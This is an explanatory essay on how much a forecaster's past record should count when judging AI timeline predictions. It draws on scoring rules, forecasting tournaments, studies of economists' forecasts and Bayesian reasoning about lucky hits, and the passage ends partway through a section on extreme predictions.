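# Whether a forecaster's past accuracy should raise trust in their AI timeline predictions

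## What is a forecasting record, and what is it meant to show?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Ideally it gives probabilities for many dates, though the public usually hears a single year. Nobody can check a timeline until the time comes, but governments, companies and students choosing a career have to decide sooner. They therefore look for some other reason to believe one forecaster over another, and they often hear that a forecaster was right before. A track record is the full set of a person's earlier predictions that can be checked against what happened, including the wrong ones. People disagree about how much a good record should raise trust in a prediction about AI. Some treat it as the best evidence available, while others think only the argument behind the forecast counts.

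When one should expect advanced AI to arrive currently varies by decades, depending on which forecasters one trusts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel between 20 April and 11 May. Some panelists are domain experts, who have specialist knowledge of AI. Others are superforecasters, who earned the label through top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. The median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, but put the 50% point at 2047. Six months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would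 likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI's policy team.

The two groups' forecasts, twenty years apart, are for different events. The panel's AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panel was asked when more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues call the Superhuman AI Researcher covers only AI research. It is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AIs than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

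Different definitions don't fully explain the gap. The same group also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition requires more ability than the panel's but sets no cost limit, and the group's members put the chance of such AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it comes this century. Someone who held exactly the median answers, including the 80% chance that AGI comes this century, would put the overall chance at about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Some of the remaining difference may come from newer information. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single influence was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, and the panel had answered months before it came out. The rest looks like disagreement about how AI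 will develop.

Other forecasts fall between these and beyond them. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, publishes a running community median. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, recently shortened an earlier estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what five kinds of forecaster expect, covers a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives both of that survey's medians.

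| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Full automation of AI research | Likely in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
| AGI, as Hassabis uses the word | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026) |
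| First general AI system | Four conditions, including robotic skills | Median November 2030 (Metaculus, late July 2026) |
| AGI, as the expert panel defines it | 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, with a cost limit | Medians 2047 and 2050, if this century (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task better or more cheaply than humans | Median 2047 (80,000 Hours, survey of 2023) |
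| Automation of all occupations | No job left that needs a human | Median 2116 (AI Futures Project, survey of 2023) |

The last two rows come from the same survey, but their answers are sixty-nine years apart. That gap is hard to justify because, as 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Anyone grading these researchers later will first have to decide which answer to treat as their timeline.

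### How scoring works

Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade a weather forecast when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now goes by the name of Brier score. It needs a resolved question, meaning one whose answer is now known under rules fixed in advance. Take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result:

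(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64. A record's score is the average over all its questions. (The original version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures. The numbers here use the single-gap version.)

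A score means little without a baseline. Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts, which averaged about 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who knew that frequency but couldn't tell one day from another, and so gave 30% every time, would have scored 0.21. The gap between the two scores is the evidence of skill. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who rules out rain every morning scores 0.01, which is an excellent score but shows no skill. A record of easy AI predictions, such as that next year's models will be better than this year's, has the same problem.

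The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who, by moving from 99% to 99.9%, gains 0.009 if right and loses an extra 2.3 if wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores negative infinity, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

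Under both rules, forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose a website scored forecasters by the probability they put on the correct answer, and the question was whether a fair die would show a six. A forecaster who honestly said 17% would average 0.72, while one who believed 17% but said 5% would average 0.80, despite giving a worse forecast.

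Calibration is a different property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier also checked calibration in a series of 85 rain forecasts, and found that it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster gave 80% or more. That forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but was far too confident when predicting rain. Conversely, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella. So being well calibrated doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

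### Why a timeline is hard to score

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. The Brier score on that question is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if AGI arrives by then and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −0.69 either way. The outcome therefore doesn't affect the forecaster's score on the 50% date, which is the one people usually quote.

For other dates in the same forecast, the score does depend on the outcome, and so does a comparison with a rival. A second forecaster who gives 10% by the end of 2029 will score 0.81 if AGI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't, so one of the two will come out well ahead. But this will happen only once, and a single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Metaculus illustrates this with an event that has an 80% chance of happening. On the site's scale, where higher is better, an honest forecast of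 80% earns 68 points if the event happens, and an exaggerated 99% earns 99. If the event doesn't happen, the honest forecaster loses 132 points and the exaggerator loses 564. Exaggerating is therefore a bad policy overall, even though it scores better four times out of five. A short record can easily miss this because it may not include a case where the event didn't happen.

Splitting a timeline into ten yearly questions does not help much either. One arrival date settles all ten, so they are much closer to one test than to ten. Metaculus typically changes the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments for a similar reason.

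A median date is also a weaker claim than it sounds. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model update, Eli Lifland forecast when the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company, would arrive. Lifland gave it a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Arrival in 2028 or in 2070 would fall inside the range to which Lifland gave 80%, so neither would refute the forecast, though in either case it would score worse than a forecast that had put more probability near the right year.

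Because that forecast has a long tail to the right, its median is also later than its mode, the single date the forecaster thinks most likely. The mode can be years earlier. This difference has caused confusion about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes, month by month, AI reaching superhuman ability in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. A critic who marks the scenario wrong on 1 January 2028 will be grading a forecast of the most likely year as if it were a median forecast.

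The order in which questions resolve can also distort a record. A question like "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Metaculus built a correction for this into its scoring, because forecasters could otherwise game such questions by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Informal records have no such correction. Halfway through the period, all of a bold forecaster's resolved "before 2030" predictions are correct, because the ones that will prove wrong are still open.

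Forecasters also revise their predictions, so anyone grading them has to choose which version to grade. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Metaculus averages across all of a forecaster's predictions on a question, weighting each by how long it stood, while a newspaper profile usually picks one.

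Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. By Huang's usage, every forecast of AGI by 2026 was correct. Careful definitions have problems too. The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what a company would prefer to do if it had to choose, which outsiders may never observe. The 2027 forecast also no longer applies if governments or companies deliberately slow progress.

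### What "they were right before" claims

People still argue from records, and some of the records are impressive. Kokotajlo and colleagues list "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed their scenario. Scott Alexander, a co-author, introduced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* by citing a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI. "He got it all right", Alexander wrote, but he then noted some errors. Kokotajlo had misdated the American restrictions on chip exports and AI's first win over humans at the board game Diplomacy, and had expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, criticized forecasters for updating too late, but added, "Past predictive failures are not what is important." Mowshowitz relied instead on current evidence to put the chance of a Superhuman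 AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

"Trust this person, they were right before" runs three claims together, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

The most basic claim is that the record shows skill rather than luck. But so many people publish predictions about AI that a few will look prescient even if none has any special ability, and those few are the ones the public hears about. Kokotajlo's old post was also written in prose, without a stated probability for each event, so a grader has to judge what counts as a hit and how surprising each hit was at the time.

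The next issue is transfer, meaning whether skill measured on one set of questions carries over to questions of another kind or a longer range. 80,000 Hours lists this as a weakness of all three groups of expert forecasters in its review, because they had shown their ability on near-term current events, whereas an AI timeline concerns something distant and without precedent. There is already some reason to worry. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters underestimated the last eighteen months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

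The remaining claim is that the record supports this particular date. Even real, transferable skill may not settle much here, because skilled forecasters disagree. A group of superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record and more interest in AI, gave it a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, but a reader who wanted to follow the best record would still have had to choose between them.

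A record is also evidence about a forecasting method as much as about a person. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo wrote that he had learned to trust his intuitive sense of where things are headed because it had worked well over the years, and gave the 2021 post as an example of almost pure intuition. But his timeline at that point came mostly from a quantitative model, which gave later dates than his intuition did. His past successes are evidence for his intuition, but it is much less clear how much they support the model's date.

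The sections that follow test these claims in turn, beginning with whether accurate forecasters stay accurate at all.

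## Do accurate forecasters stay accurate?

Accurate forecasters mostly stay accurate in large forecasting tournaments, and this is the best argument for taking track records seriously. In these tournaments, hundreds or thousands of people give probabilities for the same questions, and every answer is scored. If accuracy were only luck, one year's top forecasters would be scattered throughout the next year's ranking.

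Early results were discouraging. Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The questions reached up to five years ahead and included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed this research for AI Impacts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and reported that many of Tetlock's experts did worse than chance and all of them did worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend.

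Even so, some experts were reliably less bad than others. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists correlations from Tetlock's book, where 1 means that one measure predicts another perfectly and 0 means that it is no help. Experts who were well calibrated on short-range questions tended to be well calibrated on long-range ones, with a correlation of 0.53. Calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. More famous experts tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33, so picking forecasters by how often they appear in the news may favor overconfident ones.

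### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament for five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. It began with 2,246 volunteers, most of whom entered probabilities on a website while the rest traded on prediction markets. They faced 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their answers as often as they liked.

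After the first year, the researchers picked out the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, and called them superforecasters. The researchers expected these people's scores to drift back towards the average if luck had put them on top, but the scores did not drift back at all. On forecasts made in a question's first week, when the least was known, superforecasters averaged about 0.13 in the second year on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. Members of ordinary teams averaged 0.19 to 0.20, and people working alone averaged 0.21 to 0.23. In a question's final week, superforecasters averaged under 0.04, less than half the ordinary teams' score.

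The superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions and many topics, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). In it, members of the project review all four years and their own 2015 paper about superforecasters.

But the researchers also put the 60 into five elite teams of twelve, where members could share news, argue and correct each other. The same experiment had shown that working in a team makes ordinary forecasters more accurate. The superforecasters' second-year scores therefore reflect both whatever skill they already had and help from unusually good teammates, so the scores alone don't show how much individual skill persisted. A cleaner test would have left half of the top performers where they were.

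Kokotajlo reports that, across all the project's forecasters, one year's performance correlated with the next year's at 0.65, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. That 70% is higher than the correlation would suggest. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The elite teams probably explain part of the difference. Forecasters may also have been able to keep the title without finishing in the top 2% a second time.

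Atanasov and Himmelstein cite correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons. The leaderboards compared forecasters only with others in the same experimental group, so nobody could rank higher just by having been given training or teammates. That may be why these correlations are lower than 0.65.

The correlation determines how far a top forecaster should be expected to fall back toward the average. Again assuming a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. Multiplying that lead by the correlation gives the expected lead next time. With a correlation of 0.65, someone in last year's top 2% should land around the 94th percentile, and with 0.44, around the 86th. Both are still much better than average, but outside the top 2%.

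Market profits were a weaker guide to future performance than scored probabilities. Among traders on the project's prediction markets, earnings ranks in consecutive seasons correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18. Winnings from bets or investments are therefore noisier evidence of a forecaster's skill than a list of scored probabilities.

### Past scores against other clues

Past accuracy is only one way to predict who will be accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared it with more than a dozen other predictors, using 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and tested how well each predictor worked. If a predictor was based on a person's forecasts, they measured it on one half and accuracy on the other.

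| Clue | Correlation with better accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning and number skills | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | About 0 |
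| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best predictor of future accuracy. Many of the signs people use when they have no scores, such as a forecaster's degrees or confidence in their own expertise, did not predict accuracy in this sample. Thinking style was also a weaker predictor than earlier work suggested. Tetlock had found that "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who apply one big one. Among the tournament's volunteers, the same distinction had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy, too small to distinguish from chance.

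In the tournament, people who made frequent small revisions tended to be more accurate, so an AI forecaster who moves their median date every few months may be more reliable than they look. Frequent updaters scored better partly because the project averaged scores over all the days that a question stayed open, and questions get easier as news comes in. But people who made big jumps tended to be less accurate, even when the researchers measured the jumps and the accuracy on different questions.

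The 0.74 figure comes from questions that were mixed together in time. Across seasons, Atanasov and Himmelstein put the reliability of scores at about 0.45, and they conclude that assessments of skill get less reliable with time. Some of the drop may arise because one figure compares ranks and the other compares scores. Still, the drop occurred from one year to the next, within one tournament and on the same general kind of question. Trusting a forecaster's AI timeline may mean relying on a record that is five years old and covers other subjects.

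In the first season of IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 326 volunteers' scores on one half of the questions correlated at 0.36 with their scores on the other half. In the second season, with 547 people recruited and paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the correlation was 0.54. In both seasons, once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did.

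In the 20-question result, "performance" included how much people forecast as well as how accurately. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts was a better predictor than accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved. The 20-question figure also counts questions across the whole tournament, and the average volunteer answered only 14 of the 188. To identify the very best forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of people and asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months.

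### Economists who could not be told apart

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2011), in *Are some forecasters really better than others?*, found little sign that the best economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters were truly better than their colleagues, even though economic forecasting seems a likely place to find lasting skill. The forecasters are professionals who predict the same quantities repeatedly, and their forecasts can be checked against official statistics within months.

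In any such survey somebody has to come first, even if all the participants are equally good. The question is whether the leader is further ahead than luck would put them. D'Agostino and colleagues answered it with a bootstrap, a method that uses the real data to simulate what would happen by chance. The idea can be set out in four steps:

1. Score each economist's actual record, allowing for the fact that some quarters were harder to forecast than others.
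2. Create an imaginary survey in which nobody has special ability. For each quarter, take the forecasts that the economists really made and deal them out at random among the participants. Each imaginary economist now has a record stitched together from many people's forecasts.
3. Score the imaginary records, and note how good the best one is, how good the middle one is and how bad the worst one is.
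4. Repeat this many times, to see how much the scores at each rank vary when only luck is at work.

The top economists did about as well as the typical winners of the shuffled surveys, so their success is not evidence of ability. A fairly small group did worse than bad luck could explain. The records were therefore useful for deciding whom to ignore, but not for choosing among the rest.

The economists' results probably differ from the tournament volunteers' partly because the economists are more alike. They have similar training, read the same statistics and often use similar models, whereas the Good Judgment Project attracted people of very different ability and commitment. Atanasov and Himmelstein make the same point about intelligence, noting that IQ would hardly predict who did well in a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140. The test of the economists also had less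 data. A quarterly survey produces only a few results a year, and a single recession can upset everyone's forecasts at once, so a modest difference in skill could exist without showing up.

Well-known AI forecasters are in some ways closer to the economists, because they are a small, selected group who read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. Their past accuracy might distinguish them from people who have never thought about AI without being enough to rank them against each other.

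A later study suggests that forecasting skill can be real but vary with conditions. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, examined the European Central Bank's survey of forecasts for growth, inflation and unemployment. They found systematic differences in accuracy, but the ranking depended on how hard the period was to forecast. Some participants did relatively well in calm times and others in volatile ones. A person's relative accuracy also tended to carry over from one economic variable to another, so the differences were not random.

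This makes any track record harder to use in a fast-changing field. Suppose one AI forecaster did best when progress was smooth, and another did best when it jumped. Which of them to trust about the next decade depends on whether progress will be smooth or jump, and that is a large part of what people disagree about.

### Superforecasters against experts and spies

People often support superforecasters' authority by claiming that they beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. Kokotajlo quotes a version in which the Good Judgment Project did 25 or 30% better than a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where such analysts traded.

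The claim matters for AI because it seems to show that a good forecasting record is a better guide to accuracy than knowledge of the subject. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), examines it closely. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two are usernames on the forum where the review appeared.) The review separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that top forecasters beat the public or simple models, that they beat experts, and that they beat experts with access to classified information.

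*Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress, concludes from only a handful of studies that the best forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts. It does not find the huge advantage that enthusiasts had described.

The comparison with the analysts was indirect. It matched the project's best formula for combining many people's forecasts against prices on the analysts' internal market. Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions, has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. It is also unclear how seriously the analysts took the exercise, or whether they kept to subjects they knew.

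According to the passage Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters also beat the project's own prediction market, where ordinary volunteers traded, by about the same margin as they beat the analysts' market. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, which suggests that classified information gave the analysts little advantage. The result mostly shows that a team of proven forecasters with a good method for combining their answers can beat a market, not that experts forecast worse than other people.

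The tournaments justify only a slight preference for superforecasters over AI researchers, and only on questions like those in the tournaments.

### What made records informative, and whether AI timelines have it

Forecasters' track records were most informative when they had answered many questions, learned the results quickly, predicted a fairly stable process, and later faced similar tasks. Forecasts about next year's AI models and forecasts about the arrival of AGI meet these conditions to different degrees.

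A forecaster's record is better evidence of skill when it covers many questions, because luck averages out. The arrival of AGI is a single event, but AI forecasters can also predict benchmark scores, company revenues, release dates, and the size of data centers. Someone who gave probabilities for fifty such things a year would soon have a record as solid as a tournament player's. Few prominent AI forecasters have done this.

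Feedback lets outsiders score forecasters and shows forecasters their own mistakes. Mellers and colleagues were initially unsure whether anyone could develop skill at geopolitical forecasting, partly because most of their questions took a long time to resolve, even though the average was only about three months. Forecasts of next year's AI models get feedback nearly as fast. Forecasters whose timelines reach to 2040 get no feedback on their main claim until it is too late to learn from it, though progress along the way can show whether they are on course. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, looked at data from two public forecasting sites and noted that few scored forecasts anywhere look more than about a year ahead.

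Good forecasters can keep an edge over somewhat longer periods. Kokotajlo notes that superforecasters in the tournament were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. But in the same review, Kokotajlo describes geopolitical events as somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years out.

Stability is harder to judge for AI. Some inputs, such as spending on computing power, have followed steady trends for years, and a forecaster who extended those trends would have a good record. But the shortest timelines depend on a break in the process, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. A good record from before such a break is evidence that a forecaster understood the old process, but, as with the economists in Rich and Tracy's study, that forecaster may not do best in the new one.

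Predicting AGI is related to predicting next year's benchmark scores, and more closely than to predicting whether Berlusconi will resign. Tetlock found a correlation of 0.53 between short-range and long-range calibration, which is also mildly encouraging. But being well calibrated on questions about the next five years is still different from knowing when an unprecedented technology will arrive.

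Near-term AI forecasts can meet the conditions on number and feedback, and perhaps those on stability and similarity, if forecasters answer enough questions that can be scored. A forecast of when AGI will arrive meets none of the four in full. Atanasov and Himmelstein similarly rate past accuracy as having low value for spotting skill in a hypothetical public tournament on existential risk, because some questions would run for a hundred years and too few would resolve in time.

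Their preferred substitute in that case is closeness to the crowd's forecast, which anyone can measure before the answer is known. It worked well in the Good Judgment Project because the crowd there was usually about right. The method depends on the crowd having no shared bias, which has not been true of recent AI forecasting. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated the last eighteen months of progress, so scoring forecasters by their closeness to the consensus would have penalized the few who expected what happened.

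## How much can a few correct calls prove?

Few AI forecasters have answered the hundred or more scored questions needed to identify the best tournament players. Most instead have a handful of striking calls, such as those in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. A correct call proves less if people without special skill often get such calls right too. How much it proves can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

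Assume that 5% of the people who publish AI forecasts are skilled. A bold call comes true 30% of the time if a skilled person makes it, and 5% of the time if anyone else does. (All three figures are invented for illustration.) If 1,000 forecasters make one bold call each, 15 of the 50 skilled ones will be right, but so will about 47 of the 950 others. The chance that someone with a hit is skilled is therefore:

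P(skilled | hit) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.0625 = 24%

One correct call raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 5% to 24%, but about three in four forecasters who made one were still lucky.

A likelihood ratio makes the same calculation quicker. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true, which here is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The odds of skill start at 1 to 19. A hit multiplies them by six, making them 6 to 19, and a second, independent hit makes them 36 to 19, which is a 65% probability of skill.

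The answer also depends heavily on how common skill was to begin with:

| Share of forecasters who are skilled | After one hit | After two independent hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 24% | 65% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% |

Two people can agree about everything a forecaster got right and still disagree about how much to trust the forecaster, because one thinks skill at predicting AI is rare and the other doesn't.

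Even when a forecaster is probably skilled, their next bold call is still much more likely to be wrong than right. After two correct calls, the chance that a third bold call comes true is 0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 5%, or about 21%. That is more than three times the 6% chance for a stranger's bold call. If we were certain that the forecaster was skilled, the chance would still be only 30%.

### Thirty correct details are not thirty tests

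The second correct prediction raised the chance of skill to 65% only because it was independent of the first. Suppose instead that a forecaster predicts that language models will improve quickly and that companies will spend far more on the chips that run them. Once the first prediction has come true, the second is likely to come true whoever made it. If skilled and unskilled forecasters then both have a 90% chance of being right about the second, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of skill stays at 24%.

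A scenario with thirty correct details has this problem on a larger scale. Most of the details in a story about rapid AI progress follow from the premise that progress will be rapid, so anyone who accepted the premise, for good reasons or bad, could have filled in many of them. Treating each detail as an independent test with a likelihood ratio of just 2 would multiply the odds of skill by about a billion, which overstates the evidence.

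The details may still provide some evidence of skill. Suppose that, once the premise has come true, each detail has a 90% chance of being right if the author is skilled and 85% if not. Thirty correct details then multiply the odds that the author is skilled by (0.90 / 0.85)³⁰, or about 5.6, slightly less than one more independent bold call would.

A rough statistical formula treats *n* predictions with an average pairwise correlation of *ρ* as carrying about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Thirty predictions with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about two. A grader can divide the same page of prose into ten claims or fifty, but the formula avoids this problem because splitting a claim raises the correlation as well as *n*.

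The same caution applies when a forecaster's scenario fails. If AI progress had stalled in 2022, a critic could have listed thirty errors in a scenario of rapid progress, but most of them would have come from the same mistaken assumption.

### The misses that nobody counts

A miss is also evidence. In the example, skilled forecasters miss 70% of the time and others miss 95% of the time, so each miss multiplies the odds of skill by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. Six misses cancel one hit, so someone who got one of seven bold calls right is no more likely to be skilled than someone with no track record.

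Audiences rarely see a forecaster's misses. An unskilled forecaster who makes 20 independent bold calls, each with a 5% chance of being right, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of getting at least one right, and a skilled one is almost certain to. If a listener learns only that the forecaster "has called a big one", the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and the probability that the forecaster is skilled rises from 5% to less than 8%. If the listener saw a full record of one hit and nineteen misses, that probability would fall to about one in a thousand.

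Selection also occurs when people single out the most accurate forecasters from a large group. *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* (Gardner) discusses the octopus that became famous for picking winners at the football World Cup. The odds of calling eight coin flips in a row are 1 in 256, but thousands of pundits had also predicted the results, so a few perfect records were bound to turn up. Among 10,000 people guessing at random, about 39 would get all eight right. If one more person really could foresee the results, an observer couldn't tell that person from the other 39 by their records.

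A larger crowd of forecasters doesn't by itself weaken the evidence. With 100,000 forecasters instead of 1,000, the chance of skill after one hit would still be 24%, because the numbers of skilled and lucky people with hits would both be a hundred times larger. With a large crowd, listeners go wrong when they forget how rare skill is and treat "1 in 256" as the chance that a particular winner was lucky.

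### Telling two good forecasters apart

Picking the better of two competent forecasters is harder than telling a competent forecaster from a guesser. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities are typically 10 percentage points away from the true chance of each event, and a rival's are typically 17 points away. An error adds the square of its size to the expected Brier score, so the better forecaster's average score will be lower by about 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

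Luck affects the scores on a single question far more than the 0.02 difference in skill does. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the standard deviation of the gap between two people's scores on a question is at most about the typical difference between their probabilities. If this pair's errors are unrelated, their probabilities will typically differ by 20 percentage points, so the standard deviation is about 0.2. Averaging over *N* independent questions shrinks it to 0.2 / √*N*. After 100 questions it is 0.02, as large as the difference in skill. After 400 it is 0.01, so the difference in skill is two standard errors, roughly the usual minimum for calling a difference real.

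With 100 questions, the worse forecaster still comes out ahead about 16% of the time, and with 20 questions about a third of the time. Someone who published ten scorable AI predictions a year would need forty years to reach 400.

MacKay won the University of York mathematics department's prediction contest for the 2010 World Cup, which covered 64 matches. The margin over the runner-up, who had been copying bookmakers' odds, was 0.002. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before the others should concede that the best forecaster won, so MacKay put the victory down to luck.

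*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation study by a Metaculus employee in the Metaculus Journal, gave similar results with the logarithmic score. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true chances, with others who were off by varying amounts. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference in scores was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. The simulated questions were also all independent, which real questions seldom are.

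When there are many contestants, the winner may not be among the best. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 people and 100 questions, in which people's typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th best forecaster, and the very best never won. This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. People who are typically 10 points off err in different directions, and there are so many of them that a few happen to err towards the actual outcome on most of the questions.

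Real tournaments are less extreme than this, since people who do well one year tend to do well the next. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though less often than one might guess. Aldous also points out that everyone's errors are independent in the model, whereas people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

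Nearly all of the recent AI forecasts that Todd graded were too low. When progress outpaces most forecasts, the best scores go both to people who understood what was coming and to people who always expect too much too soon. We can't tell the two groups apart using scores from that period alone. Scores from a period of disappointing progress would help, but there are few from recent years.

### When a big hit is a bad sign

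Some correct calls should even lower trust. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang argued that successfully predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes a study of survey predictions that about 50 economists made between July 2002 and July 2005, on matters such as inflation and unemployment. The researchers counted a prediction or an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They then checked whether the economists who had correctly called extreme outcomes were also more accurate overall.

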